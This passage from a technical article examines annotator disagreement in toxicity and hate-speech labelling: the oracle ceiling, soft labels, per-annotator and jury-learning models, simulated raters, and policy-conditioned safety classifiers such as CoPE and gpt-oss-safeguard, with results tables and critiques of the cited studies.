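| Toxicity of comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
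| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Object in a photograph | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The correction changes almost nothing for adult content, so nearly all the disagreement about that label was stable. The credibility result is the least certain of the three contested ones. It comes from 26 crowd workers' ratings of 50 articles, with no repeated labels, and the whole rise from 49.1% to 62.6% depends on the estimated slip rate of 30%.

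The recommender method clearly overestimates slips in some data. It gives a slip rate of 10% for ambiguous words, although 98.7% of the labels matched the majority, so the true rate can hardly be more than 1%. On toxicity, where the researchers could use both methods, it raises the oracle's ROC AUC from 0.734 to 0.806. Anyone comparing two published limits should check how each was estimated.

The toxicity result is the best known, usually quoted as a fall in performance from 0.95 to 0.73, but the two numbers describe different classifiers. The best published model had a ROC AUC of 0.95 against majority labels, while 0.73 is the oracle's score against individual annotators. Stanford HAI's article about the research, *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), reports that "AI models achieved only .73" on toxicity, but that figure didn't come from a deployed model.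 The researchers did test one real model, an LSTM (an older type of neural network) with a design popular among entrants to Jigsaw's public competition. It scored 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 after the adjustment.

By this measure, a better model could have improved on the LSTM by less than one point. The oracle's precision and recall show what limited them both. Its precision was 77%, so when it called a comment toxic, about three quarters of annotators agreed. Its recall was only 49%, so about half of all sincere "toxic" opinions concerned comments that most annotators considered harmless, and a classifier that follows the majority cannot flag those comments.

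However, a model could reach a higher ROC AUC than the oracle's 0.73. The oracle outputs only yes or no, and ROC AUC gives half credit for a tie. If no annotators find one comment toxic and 40% find another toxic, the oracle labels both non-toxic and gets half credit, whereas a model that scores them 0 and 0.4 ranks them correctly and gets full credit. A model that ranked every comment by the share of annotators who find it toxic would therefore beat the oracle.

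The LSTM's adjusted ROC AUC of 0.726 seems to have the same problem. If about 9% of the test labels were "toxic", the published precision and recall give exactly that figure for yes-or-no answers. The unadjusted 0.973 can only have come from graded scores, so part of the drop probably reflects the loss of grading rather than disagreement between annotators. The precision and recall figures don't have this problem, and they are more useful to a site that must keep or remove each comment.

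Gordon and colleagues checked their correction on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled three or more times, taking each person's most frequent answer as their primary label. The estimated slip rate was 11.2%, close to the 10.1% they observed. When they kept only one label per annotator, the correction moved the oracle's accuracy 27% of the way towards its value on the primary labels and its ROC AUC 36% of the way, so most of the error from having only one label per person remained.

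### What a low limit leaves open

A model can still predict the majority's label well when the limit is low. The LSTM did, with a score of 0.973, which is close to a perfect ranking. A model may also be able to predict how opinion divides, which is the purpose of soft labels.

The limit is also weak evidence of whether a model can learn a written standard, because it applies only to the personal reactions that Jigsaw's annotators gave to one question. The same comments can have a very different limit when annotators are asked another question. For example, agreement on Röttger's disputed posts rose from a κ of 0.20 to 0.78 when a detailed guideline replaced personal opinion.

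*Hatemoji* (2021), a set of test cases for hate expressed through emoji, is another example of people applying a standard in the same way. Three experienced annotators received extensive prescriptive guidelines and training, then labelled 3,930 cases as hateful or not. The researchers reviewed the 289 cases that had caused disagreement or seemed unrealistic, and interviewed the annotators to find out whether the case was flawed or the annotator had made a mistake. They replaced 119 cases and finished with a κ of 0.85. Removing ambiguous cases raised that figure, and a platform can't do the same with its users' posts. But more than 90% of the original cases caused no disagreement even in the first round.

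Gordon and colleagues doubt that definitions help much. They cite the experiment by Ross and colleagues in which Twitter's short definition hardly improved agreement, and they expect much of the disagreement over harassment to last until people everywhere agree on what harassment is. The Stanford HAI article adds that precise definitions may lead annotators to suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. That would make descriptive labels inaccurate, but prescriptive labelling requires annotators to set their own views aside. Users may still dislike the resulting decisions, and the platform can estimate how many will by asking a separate group for their opinions.

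The limit also gives each annotator one vote, so it disadvantages minorities just as any majority vote does, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who wants to give a small group's opinion more weight has to decide how much before computing the limit, because this disadvantage is not visible in the result.

### Expert labels at Google

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025), from Google's advertising team, is one of the few published comparisons between models trained on experts' and crowd workers' labels for a real policy. It covers two tasks in detecting unsafe advertisements. The team fine-tuned two small Gemini models, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters, on about 100,000 crowd labels per task and compared them with versions fine-tuned on a few hundred expert labels.

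To choose advertisements for the experts to label, the team first had a language model label a large collection, then grouped similar advertisements and looked for pairs that were nearly alike but had received different labels. The experts labelled those pairs. The team used some of the experts' labels to fine-tune the model and the rest to test it, then repeated the process with the improved model until it stopped improving. The table gives agreement as κ.

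| Comparison | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model, crowd labels, with experts | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, expert labels, with experts | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Smaller model, crowd labels, with experts | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, expert labels, with experts | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model performed better when trained on roughly 250 to 450 expert labels than on 100,000 crowd labels. Krause and Chang report that larger models in production have needed up to 10,000 times less data without losing quality. In their experience, expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' κ is above 0.8.

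The experts' judgement may not explain all of this, because the team changed other things at the same time. The expert-labelled advertisements were the ones most likely to confuse the model, so each label was more useful for training than a label on an obvious case. About 40% of them broke the policy, compared with about 5% of the crowd-labelled ones. The test examples came from the same selection as the expert-labelled advertisements, which favoured the models trained on expert labels. A model trained on data with 5% violations will miss many violations in a test set where they make up 40%. To measure the value of expertise alone, the team could have asked crowd workers to label the same few hundred advertisements.

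The smaller model gained almost nothing from expert labels, so its capacity was probably the obstacle. The larger one stopped improving at 0.56 and 0.38, well below the experts' 0.81 and 0.78. The experts' agreement shows that people can apply these policies fairly consistently, even though both small models had not learned to. A developer who measured only the models might have concluded that the policies were too subjective.

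A good model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, although Krause and Chang treat the experts' agreement as the ceiling. Suppose half the advertisements break the policy, and two experts who understand it perfectly each mislabel 10% of them by mistake, independently of each other. The experts will agree with each other on 82%, for a κ of 0.64, while a model that makes no mistakes will agree with each of them on 90%, for a κ of 0.80. The gap is similar when the disagreement is stable. On a comment that divides people 75 to 25, two annotators picked at random agree 62.5% of the time, but the best decision agrees with 75% of annotators.

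### When either answer would be reasonable

Gordon's method assumes that every annotator has one primary label and is dissatisfied with the other, but some annotators might accept either. A person who reads the bus comment may think both labels are defensible, tick "not toxic" because the form allows only one answer, and have no complaint if the site removes the comment. The method would count her as dissatisfied, which makes the limit too low. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

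*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem in automated judges, language models that rate texts in place of people. Rating indeterminacy means that a rater could reasonably give more than one answer. Developers usually choose a judge by how often it matches people's answers on a form that allows only one. That comparison does not separate how a judge interprets a text from how it picks one answer when several are reasonable.

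Suppose people label 100 comments as "toxic" or "not toxic". Either label is reasonable for 30 of the comments, and people always choose "not toxic" for those. Judge A agrees with people about which labels are reasonable for every comment, but answers "toxic" when both are, so it matches their labels on 70 comments. Judge B answers "not toxic" for the 30 ambiguous comments, as people do, but mislabels 20 of the 70 clear ones, so it matches on 80. A developer who picks the judge that matches people most often would choose B, even though only B gets clear comments wrong.

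Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable and comparing the judge's marks with theirs. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen this way. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), found a gap of 34% when five models rated the toxicity of texts from Civil Comments.

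The language models differed widely in how they answered when in doubt. On a task about whether a summary was fluent, the researchers estimated how often a model that had answered no would also have accepted yes. The estimates ranged from 10% to 53%. The researchers had no such data for people, because the existing datasets recorded only one answer per rater, so they simulated a range of possible rates. The results show how badly the usual method can go wrong, but not how often people think both answers are reasonable.

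The simplest remedy is to leave raters less to decide for themselves, either by adding a clearly defined "maybe" to the form or by stating in the guideline which answer to give in doubtful cases. If a team has already collected its data, Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking both kinds of question about a small subset. In their simulations, 100 paired ratings were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data.

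Automated judges make slips too. Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that language models often gave the same text different scores in different runs, and that in the worst case the scores were almost arbitrary. Reiter and colleagues found that newer models are less consistent when the task design changes than when the prompt stays the same, so the repeats used to estimate a judge's slip rate should include a different layout or wording.

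### A pilot that estimates the limit

Gordon and colleagues point out that a thousand examples may be too few to train a good classifier but are enough to estimate the oracle's performance, which requires only the votes on each example. Before paying for the full dataset, a team can therefore find out whether any classifier could satisfy enough people.

Suppose a team wants to train a classifier on users' opinions about which posts are toxic. It recruits 50 people from the population whose opinions matter and has each label 200 of 1,000 posts, so that every post gets ten labels. Each person then labels 30 of their posts again. *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about manipulation in messages to and from teenagers, used a similar schedule, in which annotators labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again without access to their earlier answers. The team's 11,500 labels would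 cost $575 at the five cents per answer that Balagopalan and colleagues paid.

The team should not use the same votes to choose the majority label and to measure support for it. If a population is evenly divided over a post, the majority among ten people drawn from it will average 62% by chance alone. To avoid this inflation, the team can split ten annotators into two groups of five, use one group to choose the label for each post, and count how many in the other group agree. The result will be slightly too low, because five annotators will sometimes choose the answer that is less popular in the population.

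The team then groups the posts by how the first five voted and applies the two formulas to each group. The numbers below are invented.

| First five votes | Share of posts | Other five who agree | Self-contradiction (*r*) | Slip rate (*p*) | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 70% | 95% | 8% | 4% | 99% |
| 4 to 1 | 20% | 75% | 18% | 10% | 81% |
| 3 to 2 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 20% | 63% |

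Weighted by the number of posts, the agreement is 87% before the correction and 92% after it. The last group has few posts, so it will have few repeats if the team chooses them at random. If the team instead waits for the first votes and then takes 500 repeats from each group, the standard error of each slip rate will be one or two percentage points. For a full dataset, Gordon and colleagues recommend at least ten groups, with repeated labels on at least 100 examples in each.

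The 92% limit is high partly because most posts are harmless and nearly everyone agrees about those. The team should repeat the calculation for only the posts that the first five annotators flagged, and work out what share of all "toxic" votes fall on those posts. In Jigsaw's data, the limit for those posts was 77%, and they received 49% of the "toxic" votes.

Repeated labels can't reveal a bias that annotators share, so the team needs an outside comparison. If annotators are applying a written rule, the people who wrote it can label 100 or 200 of the same posts, including some with dialect, reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse. If annotators differ from them about equally in both directions, carelessness is more likely the cause, and more labels per post will help. If nearly all the differences are in one direction or concern one dialect, more labels from the same people will repeat the error.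 A survey of opinion has no correct answers to compare against, but the team can ask annotators to explain some of their labels and look for misreadings. On another 100 posts, it can ask whether the opposite answer would also have been reasonable.

If the limit is too low and the annotators often contradict themselves, the team should look for fatigue, unclear wording or missing context before it changes anything else. If each annotator is consistent but they disagree with one another, buying more labels will only measure the disagreement more precisely. In that case, the team can give a second group a written rule and see whether agreement improves, send contested posts to human moderators, or train the model to predict how annotators will split.

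## Training on disagreement instead of a single label

A model can learn how annotators will disagree only if its training target preserves their disagreement. The developer can train the model on the share of votes for each answer, give it a separate output for each annotator, or give it a description of an annotator and train it to predict that annotator's answer.

### Soft labels

Soft labels need the least data, because the developer only has to count votes. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the answer in the label. If the model gives "toxic" a probability *p* and the target is *t*, the loss is:

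loss = −*t* ln *p* − (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *p*)

Six of the ten annotators called the bus comment harmless and four called it toxic. The majority label sets *t* to 0, and the soft label sets it to 0.4.

| Model's prediction (*p*) | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.75 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes surer that the comment is harmless. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 40%. Training moves the model's raw score, before its conversion to a probability, in proportion to the label minus the predicted probability (*t* − *p*). If the model predicts 10%, the majority label therefore pushes the score down (−0.1), while the soft label pushes it up three times as strongly (+0.3).

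Training on the soft label amounts to training on all ten votes as separate examples. A model trained on majority labels also learns some of the disagreement, since similar comments go to different annotators and get different majorities, but it learns the wrong proportions. If 20% of people would call a phrase toxic, the majority of three random annotators will call it toxic only about 10% of the time, so the model would learn 10%.

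A perfect prediction has a soft-label loss of 0.67 for the bus comment but zero for a unanimous comment, which makes cross-entropy awkward as a test score. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes how Learning with Disagreements, a competition in predicting divided opinion, replaced it. For yes-or-no labels, the organisers used Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between predicted and actual shares. A prediction of 10% for the bus comment scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. For rating scales, they used Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps each misplaced vote is from its correct place on the scale.

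### One output per annotator

A soft label records how many people objected but not who. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) keeps track of who gave each label by giving the model a separate output for each annotator. A shared language model, BERT, turns the post into a list of 768 numbers, and a small final layer for each annotator turns those numbers into that person's predicted label. The loss for a post is the sum of the cross-entropies for the annotators who labelled it, so the shared part learns from everyone's labels and each final layer learns only from one person's.

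The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. A pool of 18 annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three annotators per post. For each post, the researchers compared the majority of the 18 predicted labels with the majority of its actual labels.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3% | 20.5 min |
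| A separate model for each annotator | 64.0% | 46.1% | 53.5% | 158.4 min |
| Shared model, one output per annotator | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5% | 22.3 min |

The shared model had the best F1 and took barely longer to train than the ordinary model, but it missed more hate speech. Raising the ordinary model's threshold would also have raised precision and lowered recall, so some of the two-point gain in F1 may come from how readily each model labels text as hate speech.

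The spread of the 18 predictions also matched real disagreement better than the ordinary model's confidence did. But a model with a single output, trained directly to predict the amount of disagreement, did about as well as the 18 predictions. A developer who only wants to know which posts are contested therefore doesn't need the separate outputs.

The design works less well when annotators have given few labels. In a second dataset, 82 annotators had labelled Reddit posts for six emotions, and some had never marked a particular emotion as present, so their outputs for that emotion had no positive examples to train on. The shared model beat the ordinary one on only two emotions. After the researchers dropped everyone with 1,000 labels or fewer, it did better on four, though the two models' results still overlapped. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces the problem by grouping annotators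 who tend to agree and pooling their labels. It reports better results than either majority labels or a separate model for each annotator.

### Describing the rater to the model

A model can use facts about a rater instead of a long record of that rater's labels. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) trained a language model, RoBERTa, to predict the rating each person gave a comment. They put a written description of the rater before the comment, for example that the rater is a white woman aged 55 to 64 who has seen toxic comments and thinks they are a frequent problem. The ratings came from Kumar's survey, in which people rated comments from 0 to 4. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual ratings.

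| What the model received besides the comment | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 |
| An ID for the annotator | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers about online experience | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

A model given only each rater's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem also reached 0.79. A developer could thus avoid asking raters about their sexual orientation, for instance, without losing accuracy compared with using all the demographics.

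Fleisig and colleagues mainly wanted to predict what the people a comment targets think of it. They trained a second model to identify the targeted group, then averaged the predicted ratings of that group's members. The error for the group's average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. The method's weak point is identifying the group. In a check of 100 comments, the second model identified exactly the right groups for 58 and at least some of them for 81. For the other 19, the system would have averaged the predicted ratings of the wrong people.

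### Choosing a simulated jury

Fleisig's system always consults the targeted group. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the classifier's operator choose whom to consult. Earlier work led by Gordon on the oracle limit implies that every decision on a contested comment overrules someone, and jury learning requires the operator to specify whose views are overruled.

The system works as follows:

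1. A model learns to predict every annotator's rating from the comment, the annotator's ID and the groups the annotator belongs to. It adapts methods that streaming services use to predict what a subscriber will think of a film, and its loss is the squared gap between the predicted and actual rating.
2. The operator fills 12 seats by description, for instance four Black women, four conservatives and four people of any kind.
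3. The system draws 100 juries of real annotators who fit the description, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury.
4. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict. In the tests, an average of at least 1, "slightly toxic", counted as toxic.

The operator can also ask for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 0.8 from one group and 1.5 from another. A jury with nine members of the first group and three of the second averages 0.975, so the comment stays up. Replacing one member of the first group with one from the second raises the average to 1.03, and the comment comes down. This shows the operator that the verdict depends heavily on how the seats were divided.

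On Kumar's data, the full jury model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average. The average error was 0.81 for a version without annotator IDs and 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes the same prediction for every annotator. The ordinary classifier's error was highest for Black annotators, at 1.12, compared with 0.65 for the jury model.

The researchers then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 usable juries gave non-white people 2.9 times the representation they had in the dataset. On average, 13.6% (usually reported as 14%) of the juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's decisions. The moderators' choices may not account for all of this difference, because the comparison changed the model as well as the panel. The researchers could have separated the two effects by running a jury with the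 same make-up as the dataset. The study also did not test whether users preferred the changed decisions, most of which were on comments that annotators had disagreed about.

### Known raters and strangers

All of these systems did better with information about raters, but they may have learned to recognise individuals without learning how groups differ. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3 8B, a newer language model, on five datasets with ratings from 2,614 people. The tasks included judging offensiveness, politeness and the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained the model on the text alone, then on the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, a rater ID, or both.

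Annotators' demographics improved predictions a little, and their IDs improved them much more. Adding demographics to IDs brought no further gain. Neither helped noticeably for annotators who were not in the training data.

The researchers then compared people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data with people whose combination was common. Demographics helped a lot for the unique people but not consistently for the others. The model had used demographics mainly to identify individual raters. If only one rater is an Asian woman aged 60 to 69 with a graduate degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would.

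This may also explain part of Fleisig's result. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers in that study belonged to more than one annotator, so a full set of answers nearly identified the person. But IDs made Fleisig's model worse, and they helped Orlikowski's. One difference is that Fleisig and colleagues had no original IDs, so they assigned a number to each distinct set of answers. They suggest that their language model made poor use of numbers. This fits the results of Gordon and colleagues, who got a large gain from IDs on the same data with a model built to use them.

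Results from the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition also suggest that raters' earlier answers are more useful than their demographics. The competition's four tasks covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. Fifteen teams entered, and six predicted both soft labels and individual answers on all four tasks. The winning team found that showing a language model examples of a rater's earlier answers brought large gains, while demographics made almost no difference. Another team, however, found nationality and ethnicity useful for a smaller model. The three best systems all predicted individual answers first, then combined them into soft labels. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these systems, which used only ten examples per rater.

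How much the models learned about individual raters depended heavily on the task. For sarcasm, the winning system's average error was 16% of the rating scale, against 24% for always giving the most common answer. For irony, it mispredicted 28.9% of individual labels, against 31.6% for the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. The irony raters had given about 186 labels each on average and the sarcasm raters about 37, so a shortage of labels does not obviously explain the difference. None of the four tasks involved hate speech, and every rater in the test data had also appeared in training, so the results do not show how well such systems would work for a new user of a content filter.

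### Asking a language model to answer as someone else

A developer without ratings could tell a language model to answer as a member of a demographic group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models' answers with annotators' ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Without a demographic profile, the models came closest to white and college-educated annotators. A profile helped most base models, which have learned only to continue text. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, showed almost no change on average, but the profiles had opposite effects for different groups.

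The next table covers offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1. It compares how far each group's real ratings lie from the overall average with how far naming the group moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings.

| Group | Real difference | Shift in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

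The models' predictions overstated a real difference for Black annotators and showed a difference for women that did not exist in the real ratings. Specifying that an annotator was Black moved the predicted ratings about 0.3 of a step further from those of real Black annotators, on the original five-point scale. The profile of a Black woman gave the worst results. These findings support the objection that simulated raters reproduce stereotypes. The strongest current models might do better, since all the models tested had 70 billion parameters or fewer. Within that range, however, larger models gained no more from a profile than smaller ones did.

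This objection applies less to jury learning, because it predicts how real people would label a comment and shows the operator how members of a group differ. But it is only as representative as the annotators it can draw on. An operator who gives a jury seat to "a Black woman" also assumes that race and gender are the traits that matter for the comment.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, are more optimistic about language models. They argue that under common conditions a model can estimate a group's overall opinion better than human annotators can, even annotators from the group. They attribute this partly to the models' low variance. Suppose 40% of a group finds a comment toxic. One member's yes or no misses that share by 60 or 40 points, while a model that says 55% misses by only 15. However, a single member's answer is easy to beat, and a model can do so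 while still misjudging how the group differs from everyone else. Several members' answers combined would also be much harder to beat.

Language models seem better at identifying where people disagree than at identifying who disagrees. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders and found that the models differed from the coders mostly on texts where the coders also disagreed with each other. The models also disagreed with one another much more on those texts. A developer could use disagreement among models to choose which comments should get more human ratings.

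Extra reasoning does not necessarily help models predict how people disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested 60 set-ups on three tasks. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became worse at predicting disagreement. Asking models trained on human feedback to think step by step made them better. Training on problems with one right answer may teach a model to settle on a single answer even where people would disagree, though the cause remains unclear.

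### Turning predicted opinions into an action

A forum that trains its classifier on soft labels can choose how to handle contested comments. For example, it can remove comments that score above 50%, hide those between 30% and 50% behind a warning, and change either threshold without retraining. A model trained on majority labels works poorly for this because its scores understate minority views.

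Davani and colleagues suggest sending comments to human moderators when their model's predictions vary widely. This catches mistakes, because the predictions varied much more when the model got the majority label wrong. But moderators need a rule for deciding comments that people disagree about, or the outcome will depend on which moderator reviews the comment.

With a jury, the operator decides by allocating the seats. Gordon and colleagues want platforms to publish the allocation so that users can object to it, much as lawyers can challenge the selection of jurors in an American court. They also warn that a platform could use its jury to avoid taking a position of its own, and that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier.

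### Personal filters with a legal limit

A platform that gives each user a separate filter may still have to remove some content regardless of what that user tolerates. In *Personalization up to a Point*, Moscato, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated these per-user filters with Kumar's data, treating annotators as users and any rating above "not at all toxic" as a wish to have the comment filtered. They used Davani's design, which has one output per person.

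Personal filters matched users' own labels better than a single filter trained on majority labels, with an F1 of 0.75 against 0.69, averaged over hateful and harmless comments. The researchers classed 155 users, about 4% of the total, as "extreme" because they had accepted most comments they rated, even where the usual verdict was "hateful". For 62% of these users, the personal filter let through every comment they had labelled. On HateCheck, the extreme users' filters caught only 42% of the hateful cases, against 87% for other users' filters and 94% for the majority-trained one.

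To set a limit, the researchers added a second classifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a prompt based on the European Union's definition of illegal hate speech. That definition covers public incitement to violence or hatred against people defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. This boundary classifier blocked any comment it labelled illegal with enough confidence, regardless of the personal filter's decision. With the required confidence set at 95%, it overrode at least one decision on Kumar's comments for 6% of users. For about half of those users, the filter then matched their labels better, and for the other half it matched them worse. Across all users, the average match changed by less than one percentage point at any confidence level. On HateCheck, the extreme users' average F1 rose by more than 30 points.

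The small effect on users depends on the data. Few of the comments in Kumar's dataset triggered the boundary at 95% confidence, and Moscato and colleagues expect a larger conflict on a platform with many extremist users. Each annotator labelled only about 24 comments, and roughly a fifth of those were kept for testing, so each person's result is based on about five comments. The annotators rated how toxic the comments were but never set a filter, and rating a comment as toxic is not the same as asking a platform to hide it.

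HateCheck also matches the law imperfectly. It includes attacks on women, gay people and disabled people, whom the quoted definition does not list, so a classifier that scores well on HateCheck may block speech that the definition does not cover. Before a platform relied on such a boundary, lawyers would need to label real posts under the law of each country where the boundary applies.

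## Giving the classifier the written policy as input

Moscato and colleagues built their boundary classifier by writing the legal definition of illegal hate speech into GPT-4o-mini's prompt, rather than by training on examples. To enforce another country's law, they would only have had to replace that text. A developer who had trained an ordinary classifier on examples labelled under the first law would need new labels and another round of training.

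An ordinary classifier receives only the content and applies one definition, which is fixed in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a model is not given the policy and has to infer it from what the flagged examples have in common. A policy-conditioned classifier receives the policy along with the content and applies it. The same model can allow the bus comment under a sports forum's rule that exempts quoted slurs and remove it under a support group's rule that bans the word outright.

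This approach is usually called policy-as-prompt, after the paper by Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025). Chance and Chang see the closure of Perspective as part of a wider move towards language models that can take a written policy as input. But a language model has already learned some concept of hate speech from its earlier training, and it may apply that instead of the policy. Nobody would notice until the policy required an answer that differed from common opinion.

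### Opposite labels for the same post

Chakrabarti and colleagues designed CoPE, the classifier they trained at Zentropi, to prevent this. Each training example consists of a policy, a post and a label, and the same post appears under several policies that contradict each other. Suppose the bus comment appears under five policies, three of which ban it. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer every time, so it gets at most three right. The model has to use the policy to get all five right. A friendly greeting doesn't teach the model to do this, because every policy allows it.

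For each of seven subjects, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales, the team wrote a moderate policy and then four variants, from very permissive to very strict. They made these variants by adding or removing prohibitions and exceptions and changing the wording. For some subjects, they then made three to five further variants of each policy by deleting only a definition or a protected group. Each of these subjects had about 15 to 25 policies, all applied to the same posts.

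The small deletions probably matter more than their size suggests. If policies differed only in strictness, a model could learn to get many labels right by comparing a post's estimated severity with the policy's apparent strictness, without reading any clause closely. Deleting one religion from the list of protected groups defeats this shortcut, because it changes only the labels of posts about that religion.

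The method works only with policies that meet the team's standard for agreement between people, an F1 of at least 0.9. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that highly subjective categories may fall short of this standard. They suggest that the standard may be useful in itself, because policy writers have to spell out their criteria to meet it.

### How well CoPE applies policies

CoPE is a version of Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter open language model from Google, and it outputs a single 0 or 1. The researchers tested it on posts and policy variants held out of training. They compared it with GPT-4o, which received the same policies, and with Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, two safety classifiers with fixed categories. The table gives F1 scores, with a dash where a category is outside a model's fixed list.

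| Test set | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, team's own data | 91% | 87% | 74% | 80% |
| Hate speech, Ethos benchmark | 84% | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| Toxicity, own data | 90% | 75% | – | – |
| Sexual content, own data | 89% | 82% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-harm, own data | 88% | 88% | 73% | 78% |
| Harassment, own data | 73% | 30% | – | 52% |

The largest gap is on harassment. All of GPT-4o's flags were correct, but it found only 17% of the violations. CoPE found 78%, and 69% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o evidently applied the harassment policies much more narrowly than the people who settled the labels, and a different prompt might have closed part of the gap. CoPE also had the advantage of training on labels from the same process as the test labels, so it could learn how the team tends to interpret a clause, while GPT-4o had only the policy text.

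Ethos, a public collection of hate speech, removes that advantage. CoPE and GPT-4o tied on it, and the two fixed classifiers came within two points of them. Ethos uses a single definition of hate speech, so a model can do well on it without being able to follow a different one. The best evidence that CoPE uses the policy it is given is therefore its performance on the held-out variants. But those variants were related to the policies it had trained on, and average scores don't show how often its answer changed correctly when one clause changed. Measuring that requires tests with separated criteria, which the next section describes.

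The two lead authors work for Zentropi, which has a commercial interest in the result. They released the model's weights, so a platform can repeat the comparison on its own policies. The researchers did not test the model in languages other than English or examine how it treats posts by different groups, so a platform would need to test these itself.

### Models that reason about the policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models with 120 and 20 billion parameters. Each model takes a policy and some content as input, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a verdict. The models follow the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

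OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives scores on three tests. In the first, the prompt contained several policies, and the model got credit for a text only if its verdict was right under every policy. The second was the test set Markov and colleagues published in 2022, and the third was ToxicChat, a collection of messages from chatbot users.

| Model | Right under every policy | 2022 test set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
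|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The 46.3% score is low partly because a model must get every policy in a prompt right. If each prompt had contained ten policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would score 46.3%, and gpt-5-thinking's 43.2% would correspond to 91.9%. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used, so nobody else can reliably calculate the per-policy accuracy. The comparison with gpt-oss is more informative because it shows that training on policy labelling raised the same underlying model's score by almost 14 points. On ToxicChat, gpt-5-thinking did slightly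 better than either gpt-oss-safeguard model.

OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. Reasoning is also slow and uses a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning accounted for as much as 16% of the total. For subjects such as self-harm, the company therefore runs a small, fast classifier first and sends only the content it flags to Safety Reasoner. This loses some of the flexibility, because the first classifier's categories are fixed. If a game forum adds a rule against discussing cheats, but the first classifier was never trained to flag such discussions, those posts will not reach the reasoning model.

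Newer systems let the developer choose between speed and an explanation. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a compact model that accepts a free-text policy and has a fast mode for filtering traffic and a reasoning mode for reviewing decisions.

### Learning from a few hundred expert labels

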